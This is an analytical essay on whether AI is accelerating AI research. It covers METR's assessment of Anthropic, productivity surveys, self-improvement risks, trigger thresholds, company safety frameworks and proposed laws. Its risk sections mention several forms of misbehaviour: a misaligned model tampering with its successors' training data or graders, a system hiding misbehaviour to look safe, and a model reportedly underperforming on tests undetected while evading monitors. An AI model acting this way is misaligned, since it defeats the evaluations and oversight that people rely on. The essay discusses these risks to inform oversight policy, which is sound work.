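In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out the extra jobs that inflate the code figures.

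Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

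Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast. The speedup would have to cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as programming. Redwood Research thought a gain this large very unlikely.

Respondents may have answered a narrower question, such as how much faster they finish a piece of code. If an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day programming, and AI makes the programming four times as fast, the same work takes five hours, so the engineer is only 1.6 times as productive.

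An experiment that randomly assigned people to work with or without AI would give better evidence than their own estimates of how much it helps them. But people who rely on AI may refuse to take part, and those who volunteer may be the ones it helps least.

### Tests of research skill

Controlled tests don't depend on people's impressions. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

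The test shows a large improvement in one skill that AI research requires. Anthropic acknowledges that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't show that the company can train its real models 52 times as fast. Developers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code they use for expensive training runs. The test also supplies the goal and the measure of success, which researchers normally choose for themselves.

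A second experiment, also from April 2026, left more of the choices to Claude. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. On the scoring scale, the bottom was the weak supervisor's own performance and the top was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

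Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, but their compute cost only about $18,000.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is better evidence of research ability than the speed test. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a clear score makes it easy to learn from many attempts. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents may have found a method that worked better on the test than on the underlying problem.

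A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic looked through real research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

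Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, so a score of 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The judge could also be wrong, since nobody carried out the models' suggestions.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. But the rise amounts to about 17 moments, and the judge was a model from the same family as those tested.

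### The share of research led by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed directly measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

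The share of projects that Claude leads is more relevant than lines of code, since it covers research as well as programming and reflects who directs the work. It still can't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose people used to lead 100 projects and still do, but Claude now leads another 35 that nobody would have had time for. Claude's share is then 26%, but if the additional projects are minor, research is hardly any faster.

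If Claude instead took over 26% of the old work and finished it instantly, while the remaining 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. So the 26% figure is consistent with almost no acceleration or with a good deal of it.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Finding out whether progress has sped up requires measuring progress itself. METR did this at Anthropic and published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

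METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

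METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that Cunningham and colleagues used. It compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
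| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making almost two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

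The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, with released models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Adding the newest internal models makes this explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Whether there was one jump or a lasting rise in the pace matters because a single invention can cause the first, but the second needs a cause that continues.

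METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Capabilities can improve faster because people found a better training method, so a steeper curve alone does not show that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have developed these models without help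 from AI.

METR had evidence beyond the curve, but readers can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge the 80% figure.

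The redacted evidence may well be good, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

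An earlier episode shows that a short public statement can leave out a company's estimate and how uncertain it is. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

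The main estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far it applies to other abilities. Anthropic's models are reaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". If the estimate is right, AI has helped to nearly double the pace of progress without being able to do all human intellectual work.

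### How much more work a doubling requires

If progress has doubled, AI must have increased the researchers' output by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any acceleration has to come from algorithms. For example, if algorithms used to account for half of the progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since compute's contribution has not changed.

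Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, which in the standard formula means that research effort rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve three times as fast then takes nine times as much labour. The labour needed is smaller if algorithms accounted for more of the earlier progress:

| Share of earlier progress due to algorithms | How much faster algorithms must improve to double the total | Labour needed |
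|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 60% | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 5 times |

Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the figure would have to be higher, perhaps ten times. That tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported for internal models.

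The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because small changes in the estimated pace greatly change the labour needed. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers included, and algorithms accounted for 60% of earlier progress, less than three times as much labour would be enough. But if labour is a poor substitute for compute, researchers would need even more labour than the table shows.

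The same reasoning shows why a large gain for engineers can have a small effect on progress. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate is much higher, but the reasons for the gap between engineering and overall progress still apply. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

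Companies know better than outsiders how much progress comes from algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have dominated the growth in capability in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If he is right, the lower rows of the table are more realistic, and extra research labour has a larger effect on progress.

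Anthropic may still need more chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because a laboratory can use modest compute for each released model and a great deal for the experiments that improve its algorithms.

### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

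The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of faster progress. At Google DeepMind, for example, AI also wrote most of the code, but the company saw no significant change in its pace of progress.

Gemini 4 Argon, the model in the report, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. METR considered the same kind of explanation at Anthropic, but rejected faster growth in training compute as the cause.

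The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies and different indexes. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research or have better models for it. METR's lower estimate for all developers is also consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its competitors. But Google assessed itself, and neither company has published enough data for outsiders to repeat both analyses with the same method.

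A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of the term, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, for example if it only makes up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The situation may also have changed since the October report. The remark is weaker evidence than the report because it came without figures.

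### Help from AI and a loop that sustains itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. A one-off improvement in AI speeds up progress only for a while. Suppose a laboratory triples its research effort every year, and each doubling of its algorithms' efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so efficiency also triples every year. In January the laboratory gets an AI model that doubles the output of all its research, and the model never improves. Efficiency would grow faster at first, but its growth would then fall back toward tripling each year.

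Progress is twice as fast at first. But the laboratory uses up the easier improvements sooner, and after a year it is progressing only 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. To keep progress twice as fast all year, AI would have to multiply research output by two at the start and by six at the end.

METR's estimate covers a whole year. If it is right, AI's contribution probably grew during that time, as we would expect if each new Claude model was more useful to researchers than the last. But Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, and some of them went into making those better models. METR is confident that training compute did not grow *faster*, but we can't infer from this what would have happened if it had stopped growing.

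To test for self-sustaining acceleration, a company would have to hold its staff and chips constant and see whether progress still sped up. No company is likely to do this with its whole laboratory. Researchers can instead estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop from data on research inputs and results. Cunningham and colleagues did this and found that each point of capability would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic redacted the kind of data that would improve this calculation.

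Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also asks companies to publish data on algorithmic progress. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that past gains may partly reflect growing compute. Davidson thinks growing compute contributes little to the gains companies measure, because they probably measure progress every few months, and compute grows less in that time than over a decade. He is guessing about how companies measure progress, and they could easily confirm whether he is right.

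Companies have begun to share some data of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve of the company's pretraining loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in reply. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before the model goes through reinforcement learning. The curves show progress in one part of model development over several years. They leave out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and they can't show how much of the progress was due to AI.

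### What researchers expect

METR's report surprised some people who follow the subject closely, and forecasts changed after it. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is below METR's main confidence interval, but within the range METR got from other analyses of the data.

Cotra considers the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the report's public evidence does not establish that it will. Mowshowitz makes a similar extrapolation and accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck.

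*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to take the fast forecasts seriously. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and some bottlenecks may appear only when AI has taken over more of the work. For example, human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic only after Claude began to write so much code.

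Some forecasts are about automation rather than acceleration. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark knows what happens inside the company but also has a stake in its success. Even if he is right, progress could slow after full automation if each successor were much harder to improve than the last.

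Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and got an earlier date. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and that nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and could soon approach 100% if the trend continued. But Claude probably took over the easiest work to automate first, so people may continue to lead the rest for longer than the trend suggests.

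## Which threshold should trigger precautions

Nobody can yet tell whether faster progress at one company will become a self-sustaining loop. Companies and governments therefore have to decide in advance what would make them add safeguards, slow down or stop, and their choice depends on which dangers they want to prevent.

### How a fast loop could do harm

Ord gives four reasons why rapid self-improvement could be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety work. Suppose safety researchers need a year to learn how to control each new generation of models. They can keep up if one generation arrives each year, but if self-improvement brings four, developers will be using the fourth by the time researchers know how to control the first.

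AI could speed up safety research too, but perhaps not as much as capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a system that hides its misbehaviour can look safe. Governments also need time to understand and respond to a technology, and faster research doesn't give them more time. But AI systems leave detailed logs, which could make their research easier to check than human research.

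A misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could also corrupt its successors. If it helped to train the next model, it could tamper with the training data or with the program that grades the model's answers. Every later model might then inherit its aims. Misalignment could worsen even without deliberate tampering. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

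Models already help to train other models. They had a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for OpenAI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). People can catch tampering only if they look for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

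Self-improvement could also make the jumps between models larger. If a company releases a model every six months and progress becomes five times as fast, each release brings two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A fault that would have caused minor accidents in an intermediate model might first appear in one that can do serious damage. More frequent releases would make the jumps smaller, but people would still have less time to learn from each accident.

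Finally, small leads could become large ones. If one laboratory is three months ahead of another and both speed up tenfold, the same three-month gap will amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader might gain a decisive advantage, which gives every laboratory a reason not to slow down.

Of the four dangers, only the corruption of successors requires AI to do the research. The other three come from the speed of progress and would be just as serious if human researchers had caused the acceleration.

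### Reasons for doubt

None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating such scenarios as established forecasts, since many depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. Even if AI's capabilities grow faster than our ability to control them, existing safeguards may be good enough. To become a permanent catastrophe, a disaster would also have to spread, overcome attempts to stop it and leave no way to recover, and each of these steps needs its own evidence.

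This is a good reply to anyone who treats fast progress as proof of doom. It is a weaker argument against precautions, because people reasonably take precautions against dangers they can't rule out.

Other sceptics suspect that the warnings serve the companies that make them. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, worth almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Anthropic's proposal was more limited, since it expected to pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the company's account.

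Anthropic's warning could be true whatever its motives, but those motives are a reason to ask who would gain from a given rule. Costly paperwork for every developer would favour large companies, which can afford it. A ban on crossing some threshold could protect whichever company had crossed it first. A rule that applies only to companies whose AI does much of their frontier research would mainly burden the leading companies.

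### Comparing four triggers

| Trigger | When it would warn | How a company could avoid it | What a false alarm would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the all-intellectual-work definition | Possibly long after AI can do AI research | Find one kind of work that the system can't do | Restrictions on a system useful for almost everything |
| AGI by the economic definition | Before or after AI can do AI research | Choose which jobs and wages to count | Restrictions on useful systems that can't improve AI |
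| Automation of AI research | Before or near the start of a fast loop | Understate AI's share, or keep people as nominal supervisors | Slower research at a few companies |
| Measured acceleration | After progress has sped up | Withhold results from internal models | Slower research, perhaps because people had a good idea |

The ability to do all human intellectual work is a poor threshold for triggering precautions, because a system with a single lasting failure falls below it. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions would only have to find one such failure. Its AI could do all of the company's research and still not count as AGI because it was bad at cross-examining witnesses. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already sped up without a system that meets this definition of AGI.

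An economic trigger would miss Tuner, the imaginary specialist in AI research, but stop Ledger, which can't improve AI. Stopping Ledger would deprive employers of a useful tool without making self-improvement any safer. A government could still use an economic threshold to decide when to pay for retraining, since the need for retraining depends on how much paid work AI can do.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

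Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over research and how well people still oversee it. Companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to compute. Lists of what AI may do without human approval would show how much authority it has. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would take more work to set up, but it could show whether they have moved from doing research to checking AI's work.

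Any one of these figures can be misleading. The number of researchers might keep rising until automation is almost complete, because people become more valuable while a few tasks still require them. Compute's share of spending can rise without any automation. If a laboratory spends $1 billion each on staff and chips, then doubles its chip spending to run larger experiments, compute's share rises from 50% to 67%.

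Tests of research ability give an earlier warning than figures on actual use, but a model might deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. A rise in both AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the defects in its work is more worrying than a rise in either alone.

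It is also unclear how much automation should trigger precautions. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define an effective red line. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the further it is from the danger. For example, the share of code that AI writes is easy to measure, but Google DeepMind reported a large share without a significant acceleration.

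Bodkin and colleagues propose a different condition, which doesn't require a forecast. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release models.

These audits would make it harder for a system to hide something from its supervisors in code that nobody had read, but they would help less with aims hidden in a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the industry doesn't understand them well enough.

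### Measuring acceleration

Measuring an acceleration gives the most direct evidence that progress has become fast, but that evidence comes late. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, covered the preceding year. If the pace had increased tenfold at the start of that year, the warning would have come after about ten years' worth of progress at the old pace.

The cause of faster AI progress can also be hard to identify. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given test score, but warn that better data or larger training runs can also improve this figure. Slowing down after a human discovery speeds up progress would be unnecessary if the only concern were AI corrupting its successors, but not if the concern were that institutions can't keep up.

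Even an accurate measurement can't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. Ord explains that whether growth becomes singular depends on how the self-improvement loop behaves over its whole course, so measurements from a limited period can't confirm or rule out singular growth.

He suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. If the generation time fell from six months to three, a regulator could see the change after one cycle. A laboratory could hide the change by choosing what to count as a new generation, so the regulator would have to define the term. Laboratories should also report how much each cycle improved the model, because a shorter cycle that brings a smaller gain may not speed up progress.

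### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches one of them, "High", if its help, measured against a 2024 baseline, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then strengthen its security but doesn't have to slow down.

A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI looks for either of two signs:

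- The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The model makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 and sustains this for several months. A step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would then take four weeks.

At that point OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The condition on speed could delay the halt considerably. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could complete three such steps before meeting the condition, and those steps would have taken about 14 months at the 2024 pace. A company that had only doubled its pace would not meet the condition.

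The superhuman agent threshold is meant to give an earlier warning, but the term is vague. Claude already beats skilled people at speeding up training code, and the framework does not specify whether such a narrow skill counts. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes this vagueness and the lack of outside checks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI brought in external evaluators for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI itself decides whether the threshold has been met and has a financial stake in the answer, as it did with the original AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft.

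Competition could weaken the commitment too. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis of its risk management, but in August the company announced plans to revise it.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also had thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and a higher one at dramatically accelerating AI progress. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one at substantially accelerating AI progress and another at automating the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost. Anthropic's entry-level threshold would give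 the earliest warning of the four, because AI would probably reach that level well before it could replace a whole team.

### What it costs to act on a warning

OpenAI's response to another danger gives some idea of how much precautions can delay development and add to its cost. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. There had also been a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored.

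Astra turned out to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it with stronger protections on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. So a Critical rating need not stop development for long, though OpenAI decided for itself when the protections were good enough. Self-improvement would be harder to protect against this way, because OpenAI can block a customer's attempt to plan a cyberattack, but its own researchers would be using the model to build its successor.

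OpenAI acted before it had proof, which makes sense if the expected damage prevented is greater than the cost of acting. The company counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $3 billion and would prevent $300 billion of damage if the danger is real. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 1%. If it would prevent only a tenth of that damage, the chance has to be above 10%. However, a pause could increase the danger if it let a less careful rival take the lead.

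### Laws and proposals

By early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed any of the bills its members had proposed on self-improvement. The most sweeping is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, so it would apply earlier than a ban on superintelligence alone, which would be triggered very late. However, this broader ban might also cover systems that are not dangerous.

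According to the same report, Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The ban's effect would depend on how it defined the term. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the company's research and development. If the ban covered any AI that helps to build better AI, it would outlaw what the leading companies do now. If it covered only AI that builds its successor without people, progress could become very fast before the ban applied.

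The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Evaluators with access to internal models could measure acceleration sooner than outsiders can. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in three years.

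In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's wider plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

The wait would set a minimum generation time. With 60 days between models, a company could complete at most six cycles a year, and with 90 days at most four. This would rule out singular growth, but progress could still be very fast, because six cycles that each improve AI by 50% compound to an elevenfold gain. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". The rule should therefore apply to the total improvement since the last wait.

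### Choosing a trigger

The automation of AI research is the best early trigger because it is closest to what starts the self-improvement loop and doesn't depend on whether AI can do other jobs. A measured acceleration in AI progress should be a separate trigger, even if people are causing it, because fast progress is dangerous either way.

Precautions can become stricter as the evidence gets stronger. While people still direct most of the research, companies could give regulators confidential reports on how much of it is automated and how long each new generation of models takes to develop. This would be a small burden if the concern proved unfounded. Once outside evaluators could no longer rule out that AI could do nearly all the research, a company would have to wait and test each stronger model before using it to build the next. If progress passed an agreed speed, the company would have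 to slow down even if nobody knew the cause.

A pause would be harder to arrange. Anthropic argues that several leading laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The laboratories would also have to agree in advance on who decides that the threshold has been crossed and what would allow them to start again.
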